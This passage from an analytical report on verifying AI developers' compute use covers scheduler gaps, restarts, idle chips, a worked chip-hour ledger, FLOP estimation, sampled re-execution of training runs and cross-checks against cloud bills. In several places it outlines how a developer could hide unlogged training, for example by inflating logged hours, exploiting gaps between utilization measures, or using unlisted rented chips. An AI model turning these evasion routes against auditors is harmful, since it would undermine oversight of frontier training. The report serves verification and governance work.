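Scheduler records also have gaps. On one university cluster, records from the Slurm scheduler show that a job used a GPU (a graphics processor, the most common kind of AI chip) but not which model, according to the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*. A checker who wanted to account for each chip type's hours separately would have to work out the type from the machines the job held. The developer may also control the record. Anthropic wrote its own software to distribute work across chips from four suppliers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Its cloud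 companies would know which machines they had rented to Anthropic, but might not know which job each one was running.

A job can hold chips without using them, so the checker also has to look at data from the chips themselves. Monitoring software reads each chip's counters every few seconds. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduling system for large AI clusters, treats these readings as a separate measure from the allocation rate because a job waiting for data may barely use its chips.

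The opposite case matters more in a search for unlogged training. If the scheduler lists a chip as free but its counters show hours of activity, something ran on it outside the scheduler. The most common counter measures only the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can reveal activity but is a poor measure of how much arithmetic the chip did. Server administrators control these readings, and at many sites they work for the developer.

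Network equipment can provide evidence of training from outside the servers. When many machines train one model, they repeatedly exchange the results of their calculations through network switches. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's engineers have used a sudden fall in this traffic to detect a stalled run. A checker could use the same data to look for heavy traffic among chips that the developer listed as idle.

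Network switches do not carry the traffic of a job that fits inside one server, which typically holds eight chips. On Meta's research clusters, more than 90 per cent of jobs were smaller than a server, but they used less than 10 per cent of the chip time. Network records could therefore cover most chip-hours even if they missed most jobs. In a rented data centre, the cloud company usually runs the switches, so it is harder for the developer to alter the records alone.

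Companies already share this kind of data when they need to find faults. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean training project on 504 Nvidia B200s in which five organisations, including the chip maker and the storage supplier, used one monitoring system. They diagnosed a storage problem that appeared at 60 servers but had not appeared in tests with two to four. The arrangement shows that a developer can let outsiders see detailed machine records during a large run, although these organisations were not checking anyone's honesty.

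### Failed and restarted jobs

A run that has one entry in the training log may have hundreds in the scheduler. The chips in a run usually work in step, so a fault in one stops the rest, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta training job that used about 32,000 chips. At that rate, the example's flagship run, on 1,875 servers, would stop about 260 times in 60 days.

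This improves on Meta's earlier Llama 3 training run, which used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues collected incidents from 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, and 17 per cent of the incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days. After a manual restart, the engineers sometimes went back several steps and repeated them to confirm that their changes had not altered the results, which used more chip-hours without advancing the model's training.

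The checker has to join all these attempts into one run. This is sometimes easy because the scheduler keeps a job's number when it restarts the job, as Meta's research clusters did after hardware faults. But those clusters also limited jobs to seven days, so a run of several weeks would still appear as a series of jobs. Lablup studied 12 cases in which software kept retrying a failed job. These produced 73 attempts, and only a third of the cases ended in success. An attempt may hold hundreds of chips for a few minutes and leave only a scheduler record.

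The important figure for the ledger is the number of hours lost between attempts. Engineers use "effective training time" to mean the share of a run's time in which it makes progress.

- At Meta, on about 32,000 chips, effective training time was 95 to 97 per cent.
- At ByteDance, on 9,600 chips over three months, it reached 97 per cent.
- The phone maker vivo claims 99 per cent on a cluster of thousands of chips in its *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025).

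The companies measured these figures themselves, and vivo improved its figure by removing machines with a history of faults before training began. The removed machines' hours still belong in the ledger, but on a different line. Definitions of lost time also vary. Kokolis and colleagues include time spent in the queue, but a queued job holds no chips, so a checker who multiplied that lost time by the number of chips would attribute to the run chip-hours it never used.

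If the example's flagship run lost 3 to 5 per cent of its time, as Meta's did, that would be 0.65 to 1.08 million chip-hours. A log that listed only productive hours would leave this amount in the residual. If the log instead included every chip from the run's first day to its last, the checker could count some hours twice, because the run might return its chips to the scheduler after a failure and another job might use them. The safest entry lists each attempt, with the machines it held and its start and end times.

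Larger runs could lose more than half their training time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and, with the usual method, need up to 10 minutes to recover. That could leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 per cent. Meta's newer method divides the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group has to restart, which raises effective training time to 80 per cent.

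In the example, which has a capacity of 216 million chip-hours, the two methods would lose about 121 million and 43 million chip-hours. A checker therefore has to know which method the developer used before deciding how much lost time is believable. With the newer method, the number of chips at work also changes from minute to minute, so multiplying the size of the run by its length will overstate the hours of training.

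Some chip-hours are wasted without any failure. In production clusters that Lablup cites, slow machines and uneven work affected 42.5 per cent of training jobs and wasted 10.4 per cent of chip-hours. On the Korean project, a data-loading problem once made a run take more than eight hours to start. These hours belong to a logged job, so they do not add to the residual, but they make the job appear to have done more training than it did.

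Other jobs fail for good and never enter the developer's database. On the larger of Meta's research clusters, 60 per cent of jobs completed, 24 per cent failed and 10 per cent were stopped to make room for more important ones. These are shares of jobs, most of which were small, so they are a poor guide to how many hours were lost. Hardware faults, for example, affected 0.2 per cent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 per cent of chip time. Most of that time was not lost, because the jobs had saved checkpoints.

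In the example, the developer can show that 6.48 million of the 19.44 million missing chip-hours went to failed jobs. The scheduler's "failed" label would not be enough by itself, since a job can train for days and save its progress before it fails. The checker would also want to see an error from the time the job failed and confirm that the job left no usable checkpoint.

### Spares, repairs and idle chips

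The scheduler never assigned the remaining 32.4 million chip-hours in the example. Dean and Larsen would put them all in one idle category, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. These three are better counted separately, because each needs different evidence.

Large runs need spare machines so that they can restart quickly. The Korean project had 60 servers for training and three spares, almost 5 per cent of the total. According to SemiAnalysis, the customer may keep machines idle, stop less important jobs to free some, or rely on a pool that the cloud company manages. In the last case, a replacement chip may not be on the developer's list until it enters the run. If the checker adds the replacement without recording an end date for the broken chip, the calculated capacity will be too high. Spares in the example account for 8.64 million chip-hours, or 4 per cent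 of capacity.

Repairs account for another 4.32 million chip-hours. Meta tested each server in its research clusters every five minutes and took those that failed out of service until they were fixed, which produces a dated record. A checker has no standard allowance for repairs to use instead. The failure rate on one cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year, and it sometimes rose only because Meta had added a new test.

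A chip under repair may also be busy. To find chips that make occasional arithmetic errors, Meta runs the same short piece of training on a suspect server several times and compares the results. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find such a fault. In both cases, the counters would show real training on machines the developer had listed as out of service. It is normal for a few servers to do this for a day, but if hundreds of them exchanged traffic for a week, the developer would need a better explanation than repairs.

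The checker also can't require an error code for every repair. Nvidia's driver records a numbered code for many faults in the chip, but only 10 of the 17 failures in Lablup's data had one. The driver doesn't monitor network cards or optical cables, and a slow connection between a chip and its server produces no code either. Operators also exclude servers from large runs when they only suspect a fault. Three of the 63 servers in the Korean cluster accounted for more than half of all exclusions, partly because they were slow. An excluded server can still run smaller jobs, so its exclusion doesn't show that it was idle.

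The remaining chips were working properly but had no job. Even a company short of compute can have such chips, and *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) gives several reasons, drawing on records from Alibaba. A job may need chips together when the free ones are scattered across machines or too far apart on the network. The free chips may also have too few CPUs beside them, or users may have reserved them.

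Reserved chips can be hard to classify as idle or allocated, especially when plans change. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and suspended other work until it had secured the systems involved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the example's developer paused its 15,000-chip flagship run for two weeks, it would have 5.04 million chip-hours to reassign. The project might keep its reservation while nothing ran, or the scheduler might give the chips to other teams. The log should show which happened and when.

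The developer in the example reports 19.44 million chip-hours of ordinary idle time, which happens to equal the gap between its scheduler and its database. Chip counters confirm inactivity for 17.28 million of these hours. The other 2.16 million have no readings because monitoring was not working on some machines. This fault is fairly common, but without readings there is no confirmation that the chips were idle, so these hours go into the residual.

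### The quarter's ledger

The developer's account for the quarter now looks like this.

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share | Main evidence | Who usually controls it |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Final training run | 21.60 | 10% | Training log and scheduler | Developer |
| Experiments, internal inference and other R&D | 77.76 | 36% | Database and scheduler | Developer |
| Serving customers | 54.00 | 25% | Records of customer requests | Developer or cloud partner |
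| Safeguard classifiers | 10.80 | 5% | Database and scheduler | Developer |
| Failed jobs | 6.48 | 3% | Scheduler and error records | Developer and server operator |
| Spares | 8.64 | 4% | List of spares and chip counters | Server operator |
| Repairs | 4.32 | 2% | Health tests and repair records | Server operator |
| Idle time with evidence | 17.28 | 8% | Scheduler and chip counters | Developer and server operator |
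| **Residual** | **15.12** | **7%** | None | |
| **Capacity** | **216.00** | **100%** | List of chips | Chip owners and suppliers |

The invented figures are broadly in line with the published ones. The final run takes about 22 per cent of the R&D hours, near the top of Denain and Wu's range. The safeguard classifiers use a fifth as many chip-hours as the customer-facing service they monitor. OpenAI estimated a similar overhead, 20 per cent, for a new system that monitors its models when they use tools.

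The developer controls much of the evidence. For R&D, it may control both the database and the scheduler, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between the scheduler and a cloud company's network records. If the developer also runs the servers and switches, all the evidence in the table except the list of chips may come from the developer.

The residual consists of 12.96 million chip-hours that the scheduler assigned to jobs that neither the database nor the failure records explain, and the 2.16 million idle chip-hours without readings. The total is equivalent to 7,000 chips running for the whole quarter. At an MFU of 40 per cent, these chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 70 per cent of the flagship run's computation at the same MFU. The residual is also more than five times the number of chip-hours used in the official training of DeepSeek-V3.

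The checker can't judge from the total alone whether to worry, because the 12.96 million assigned hours could be a single job that held 9,000 chips for 60 days or 162,000 jobs that each held eight chips for ten hours. That many small jobs would be untidy but not extraordinary, since the larger of Meta's research clusters, with 16,000 chips, handled about 7,200 jobs a day. The checker should therefore sort the unexplained jobs by size and ask about the largest first, then use the network records to see whether any of the small ones exchanged data and might be parts of one run.

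A 7 per cent residual would also be too large for some of the rules that these accounts might support. If the developer had to give 70 per cent of its compute to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, it would have 5 per cent left for advancing capabilities. That is 10.8 million chip-hours in the quarter, which is fewer than the unexplained hours.

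## Checking whether a logged run needed the chip-hours it claims

The quarter's ledger lists 99.36 million chip-hours for the developer's final run and its other R&D. If those entries were 15 per cent too high, the work took 86.4 million chip-hours, and the chips spent the other 12.96 million on something not in the log. At an MFU of 40 per cent, that would be enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60 per cent of the flagship run's computation. The ledger would look the same whether or not the entries were inflated, and the scheduler's records might too.

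To test for this, a checker has to ask how many chip-hours each large run should have needed.

### Estimating one run in two ways

One estimate starts from the model. For each token, the model multiplies by each of its parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. This is where the six in the standard approximation comes from:

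FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits a dense transformer, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the checker should count only those. Fine-tuning may need another adjustment if some parameters are frozen, meaning that training leaves them unchanged. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), counts four operations for a frozen parameter instead of six.

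The other estimate starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to try both. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. From the model:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A checker who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure 18 times as large.

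The official training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With an assumed utilization of 40 per cent:

(2.788 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about a fifth higher than the estimate from the model formula. Most of the difference probably comes from the assumed utilization of 40 per cent, since the two figures would match at 33 per cent. The formula also leaves out some work, such as the comparisons between tokens in a transformer's attention layers, so the true utilization was probably somewhat above 33 per cent.

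The checker can reverse the calculation to estimate how many chip-hours V3 should have needed. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range of MFU for language models. The run would have taken 1.5 million chip-hours at 60 per cent MFU and 4.6 million at 20 per cent. DeepSeek's figure falls well between these two estimates, but a figure 50 per cent higher would also fit.

A checker who wants to test the claimed hours also can't calculate the utilization from them, as was done for the 33 per cent figure, because the two estimates would then always agree. The utilization has to come from another source, such as a measured test of the same code. In the ledger, if the flagship run reached an MFU of 50 per cent but the developer reported 40, the run needed only 17.28 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours. The other 4.32 million could have gone to an unlogged run.

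### Why honest estimates disagree

Even with good records, the two methods rarely produce the same estimate. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's comparison of 23 models, in which the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two.

The number format is one reason. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. With the 8-bit peak speed and the same 40 per cent utilization, the hardware estimate for V3 would be 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.4 times the estimate from the model. An MFU figure is therefore useful only if the log also gives the peak speed used to calculate it.

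Attention usually matters less. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which makes the simple figure about 6 per cent lower. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on long documents, because attention takes more computation as texts get longer.

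Recomputation can cause a larger gap. Training works backwards through the model using intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical developer that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer could be reporting honestly, because its figure covers only the operations that training requires in theory.

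MFU also leaves out the repeated operations. Hardware FLOP utilization includes them, so if they add half to the operation count, a run with an MFU of 40 per cent has a hardware utilization of 60 per cent. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could exploit the gap between the two measures to do prohibited work. Repeating the whole forward calculation once would add two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. A developer that claimed an increase of half would have to explain the difference, and the checker could inspect the code to see how much it recalculates.

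Restarts also make chips process some tokens twice, although the finished model's token count includes them only once. This loss can be small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures in Llama 3's training reduced its MFU by only about 1 per cent. Discarded branches can use far more chip-hours. If the developer in the example trained its flagship for two weeks, disliked the result and returned to an earlier checkpoint, the abandoned branch would have used 5.04 million chip-hours. An estimate based on the finished model would miss all of them, so the branch needs its own log entry and checkpoints.

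Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because generating attempts may take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. A formula that counted only training on those moves would include less than 0.2 per cent of the computation.

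The imbalance is usually smaller in language models, but it can still be large. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so generation accounts for 200 of every 260 operations, or 77 per cent. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently. If generation ran at 10 per cent utilization and training at 40 per cent, generation would take 93 per cent of the chip-hours.

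A verifier can't tell from the finished model how many answers the developer discarded during reinforcement learning. The log therefore has to include every token generated, and the developer has to keep the discarded answers, or at least enough information to regenerate them.

### What the EU rules count

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating a model's training compute. Providers may use either formula, and the Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true value is within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

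A 30 per cent margin of error is reasonable for a provider that has to estimate a run's compute before the run finishes, but it is generous for a ledger, because 30 per cent of the flagship run alone would be 6.48 million chip-hours.

The annex also shows how much an assumed utilization can matter. Assuming 50 per cent utilization, the European Commission estimates that an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the model formula to give the same result, the developer would have had to train on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. A checker would want to find out whether the utilization was far below 50 per cent or the hours included other work.

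EU regulators worry mainly that a provider will report too little compute and stay below the threshold. In a search for unlogged runs, the danger is that an entry overstates a run's compute and so accounts for chip-hours the run did not use. The cautious estimate in such a search is therefore a low one. When a run mixes number formats, for example, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, even though it may overstate the compute. That is sensible for checking a run against the threshold, but too lenient when looking for unlogged runs.

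In their chapter on verification, they suggest comparing the provider's two estimates, and perhaps a third based on energy use, and treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. They accept that this would not detect fraud, because all the inputs may come from the provider. Elsewhere they recommend averaging the two estimates, but someone checking logs should keep them separate, because the difference between them is what needs explaining.

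To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues mostly look for companies with enough chips to carry them out. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, and regulators could map large clusters using company reports, chip sales and satellite images. This could help find a developer that had reported nothing, but it would not account for the chip-hours at a known cluster.

Another proposed check is to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. If a model performs like one trained with half the compute its developer claims, the developer may have overstated the compute used. The developer may also have used poor data or an inefficient method, so the mismatch is little more than a reason to ask questions.

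A provider can follow the counting rules exactly and still leave out work that its chips did. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting almost everything a developer spends on a model.

| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | Count |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Need not count if they provided only lessons | Count |
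| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Training a teacher model whose outputs train the new one | Need not count | Count |
| Testing for dangers to society | Need not count | May leave out if it does not also improve capabilities |

Casper and colleagues fear that developers will move work into whichever category is exempt. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out recomputation and discarded branches. They also object that DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, less than $6 million, left out the training of R1, the model DeepSeek used as a teacher. In their view, the 2.788 million chip-hours in the calculation above are also only part of V3's compute.

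The argument for narrower rules is that much research does not belong to any one model. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches, which they see as adding to general knowledge much as earlier published research does. They would also exclude reusable synthetic data, although the European Commission counts it when it isn't public. Casper and colleagues admit that there will be grey areas and want developers to justify what they leave out in itemised reports.

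The disagreement is hard to settle for a threshold that applies to one model. A ledger avoids most of it because every chip-hour needs an entry, and the checker doesn't have to decide which model it belongs to. Even the safety work that Casper and colleagues would exempt has to be included. So a checker who copies a FLOP figure from a regulatory filing into the ledger has to add back whatever the rules left out.

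### Running part of the work again

Re-executing a logged run gives the checker evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own totals. To do this, the checker needs a training transcript like those in Shavit's scheme, with enough detail to repeat the run, including the code, the order of the data and the random seeds.

1. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and deposits a fingerprint of each one with an outsider.
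2. After the run, the checker chooses some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
3. For each chosen segment, the checker loads the opening checkpoint on trusted hardware and repeats the training steps with the recorded data.
4. The checker compares the result with the closing checkpoint, after confirming that both checkpoints match their deposited fingerprints.

The developer has to deposit the fingerprints before it learns which segments the checker will choose. Otherwise, it would only need to have those segments ready.

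The repeated steps are necessary because the fingerprints can't show that a checkpoint came from the claimed calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning and inference that combines both methods.

*SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs of the same procedure will end with different parameters if they start from different random values, so a checker who retrained from scratch would have no single correct result to compare with. Starting from a checkpoint avoids this problem. *SciCheck* instead tests whether the record looks like that of a genuine run. This could help identify an invented run, but it is less useful for determining how many chip-hours a real run took.

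Even when both sides start from the same checkpoint, their results can differ slightly. Chips round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. With thousands of chips, the order may vary, and the differences can grow as training continues. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that it is difficult to reproduce every bit in training software built for speed. It compares gradients, the values that determine how each parameter should change, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. Short segments make the comparison easier because errors have less time to accumulate.

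A limit that is too strict will reject honest work, but loosening it too far may let false work through. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data that a developer has designed to mislead a partial re-run is an open problem.

The checker may not have a cluster large enough to hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* deals with this by dividing the model's layers into blocks and recording the values that pass between blocks, so the checker can recompute only a few layers over a few steps. The recomputation runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps other software out.

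Even an exact match does not prove that the run took as long as the developer claims. The same training steps give the same parameters whether they took one hour or two. Deposited fingerprints don't prove it either, because they show only that a checkpoint existed by a certain time, and the developer might have finished it earlier.

To test the claimed chip-hours, the checker has to time the work as well as repeat it. A small trusted cluster can measure how fast the code runs on one type of chip, but it can't reproduce the delays that occur when 15,000 chips exchange results. A better test would be to rerun a segment on the developer's own cluster while the checker watches, provided the code is the same as in the original run. This would give an independent figure for utilization and a power reading for checking the energy records.

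### How much of the log to sample

The checker can't repeat everything, and sampling works well only against some kinds of false entry. If each segment has the same chance *s* of being in the sample, and *k* segments describe work that never happened, the chance of choosing at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

The flagship run lasted 60 days, so it has 1,440 one-hour segments of 15,000 chip-hours each. The table assumes that repeating a segment takes as many chip-hours as the original and always exposes false work.

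| Share of run repeated | Cost in chip-hours | 10 false segments (150,000 chip-hours) | 50 false segments (750,000) | 200 false segments (3 million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 216,000 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.08 million | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.16 million | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A small sample is enough to find false entries that cover a lot of computation. The checker can sample segments from the whole log in proportion to their chip-hours, which makes large jobs more likely to be picked. If 12.96 million of the 99.36 million R&D chip-hours belonged to invented jobs, 20 random segments would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one from an invented job.

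If every job were real but its logged hours were 15 per cent too high, each segment in the sample would produce the right parameters, and only the timing could reveal the problem. A slower network or a different software setting could easily cause a difference of that size. A larger sample would not help much unless the checker could measure the original run's speed with an error smaller than 15 per cent.

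The test also requires stored checkpoints. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes up roughly 12 bytes per parameter, so each one would take about 5 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. Saving one every hour for 60 days would take about 7 petabytes. Longer segments between checkpoints would reduce storage, but each test would need more compute.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects developers and governments to accept a checking system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. A 5 per cent sample could meet the 10 per cent limit if the other equipment were cheap.

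A failed match still needs an explanation because, as Cankaya notes, a stray change to one bit in memory or a bug in the checking software can look the same as cheating. If the checker treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon discredit the system, but if developers can blame every mismatch on a fault, the system will deter nobody. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors and agree how the checker can demand more evidence, step by step, until the cause is clear.

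### Keeping the transcript secret

A training transcript contains most of what a developer wants to protect, including its data, code and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak this material. Such a data centre may be hard to build when the two sides are rival governments, but an auditor under contract with one company has an easier task.

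In Cankaya's design, the developer's secrets stay in its facility. Devices on the network record what the chips send and receive, and the checker gets only signed fingerprints of those records. The checker then chooses a random sample, which the developer enters into an isolated set of machines on site. These machines repeat the work and release only what both sides have agreed to disclose. The design relies on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

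Cankaya also doubts that checking totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, would be enough for rival states to catch each other's covert development, and wants evidence that can identify each workload. That standard is much more demanding than a ledger, but it would also make overstated entries easier to find.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes parts of this design in more detail. It proposes a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, with a focus on models serving customers. It leaves the method for repeating the work to other researchers. A device at the boundary can't directly prevent an unlogged run inside, although it could make it harder to get the results out. The paper therefore suggests adding devices to the internal network, where they could capture the data that chips exchange during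 training.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a calculation without revealing it, but *OVIG* describes current systems as too resource-intensive and difficult to use routinely on large models.

Pilots are at an early stage. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial re-running would need one to five years of development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building to repeat recorded work on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and will publish its findings, including the failures. Amodo's account gives no results for either project. Both projects use far fewer chips than the 15,000 in the example's flagship run, so even good results would not show whether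 a checker could measure a large run's speed closely enough to notice that its claimed hours were 15 per cent too high.

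## Comparing the log with cloud invoices and financial records

Repeating logged work requires trusted hardware and considerable help from the developer. When a developer rents its chips from a cloud company, a checker can get evidence more easily from that company, which must record the rental to bill for it.

### What a cloud bill records

A detailed cloud bill has a separate line for each type of machine, or instance, in each account and region. Each line lists the hours the machines ran, the hourly price and any discount. The checker multiplies the machine hours by the number of chips in each machine to get chip-hours. For example, 270,000 hours on machines with eight H100s are 2.16 million chip-hours.

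The bill for a large dedicated cluster may show only a monthly charge. The checker then needs the usage records behind the bill, which show when each machine started and stopped.

Cloud invoices are useful for checking a training log because the cloud company has a reason not to undercharge for computing time, and the developer has a reason not to let itself be overcharged. But the cloud company may also have a stake in the developer. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. This is no reason to think Amazon's bills are wrong, but it makes them less independent as evidence. A lab that uses its parent company's chips, as Google DeepMind does, may have no outside invoice.

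### Three records of the same chips

Suppose the developer in the quarterly ledger rented 30,000 of its 100,000 chips from one cloud company. The checker gets the contract and usage record from the cloud company and compares them with all the work the developer logged on those chips, including experiments and inference. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

| | Contract | Cloud company's usage record | Developer's log |
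|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reserved chips, research account | – | 41.04 | 37.80 |
| Reserved chips, customer account | – | 17.28 | 17.28 |
| **All reserved chips** | **64.80** | **58.32** | **55.08** |
| Short-term chips in another region | 0 | 2.16 | 0 |

The contract covers 6.48 million more chip-hours than the developer used on the reserved chips. The cloud company's record shows that the machines were off during those hours, which is better evidence of idle time than the developer's own statement.

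Machines in the research account were on for 3.24 million chip-hours that are missing from the log, equivalent to 1,500 chips running all quarter. Someone may have forgotten to switch them off or may have used them to train a model. The cloud company charges the same either way, so the checker has to look up the machine numbers and times in the scheduler's records to find out what was running.

The short-term chips are the most important discovery. They are missing from the contract, the log and the developer's list of 100,000 chips. They could be 5,000 chips that the developer rented for 18 days. At an MFU of 40 per cent, they could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the amount used in the official training of DeepSeek-V3. Adding them raises the quarter's capacity from 216 million to 218.16 million chip-hours and the residual from 15.12 million to 17.28 million.

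A checker who compared only the totals would have missed these chips, because the total use of 60.48 million chip-hours was still below the 64.8 million in the contract. The checker should also ask the cloud company for every account linked to the developer and its subsidiaries, because the checker can't know whether a list from the developer is complete.

The comparison can't expose inflated log entries, because the bill would still match the log.

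### Why spending is a poor measure of use

Payments are often easier to find than usage records, but they can be a misleading measure of how much the chips were used. Many large contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer owes a minimum however little it uses. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and Mint explains that it must pay the difference if it spends less. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's planned computing spending over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

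Suppose a developer commits to spend at least $150 million renting chips at $3 an hour each, but uses only 40 million chip-hours. It pays $120 million for those and another $30 million to reach the minimum. A checker who divided the total payment by the hourly price would get 50 million chip-hours, 10 million more than the developer used.

An unlogged run can also leave a take-or-pay bill unchanged if it uses chips that the developer has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave while its cloud commitments remain. If demand fell, Anthropic would have more spare chips, and its minimum payments would be the same whether it left them idle or used them for training.

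Compute prices also vary. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its reserved supply, and this is typically more expensive, according to Tom's Hardware. Rijo (2026) links the company's third-quarter loss to these purchases in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, $5 billion would buy about 1.67 billion chip-hours, but at $6 it would buy half as many. The difference equals about 380,000 H100s running all quarter.

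Credits and revenue sharing can make payments smaller than the cost of the chips. A developer that pays with credits might owe nothing for millions of chip-hours. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. If a cloud company owed a developer $300 million for reselling access to its models, and the developer owed the cloud company $500 million for chips, the developer might pay only the $200 million difference. A checker who saw only that payment would underestimate the cost of the chips by 60 per cent.

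Chips that a developer owns don't produce a rental invoice. Accountants spread the chips' purchase price over their expected life, which is called depreciation. A $40 million cluster expected to last five years adds $8 million a year in expenses whether it trains a model or stays switched off, and only the electricity bill depends on what the chips do.

This may become a bigger problem as developers rely less on cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), partners will supply the property, power and day-to-day operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The partners' bills might then cover space and electricity without recording the hours each machine ran.

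### What cloud companies can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should use cloud companies to help oversee AI developers, much as they use banks to help prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, record how much computing power each customer used, check customers' claims against those records, and sometimes refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

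Cloud companies already collect, for billing, most of the information that record keeping would require them to store. To verify a customer's claims, they would also have to compare those claims with the records. For example, a developer might claim that it trained several small models, none large enough to report to the government. The cloud company would check whether the pattern of use fit that claim or looked more like one large run.

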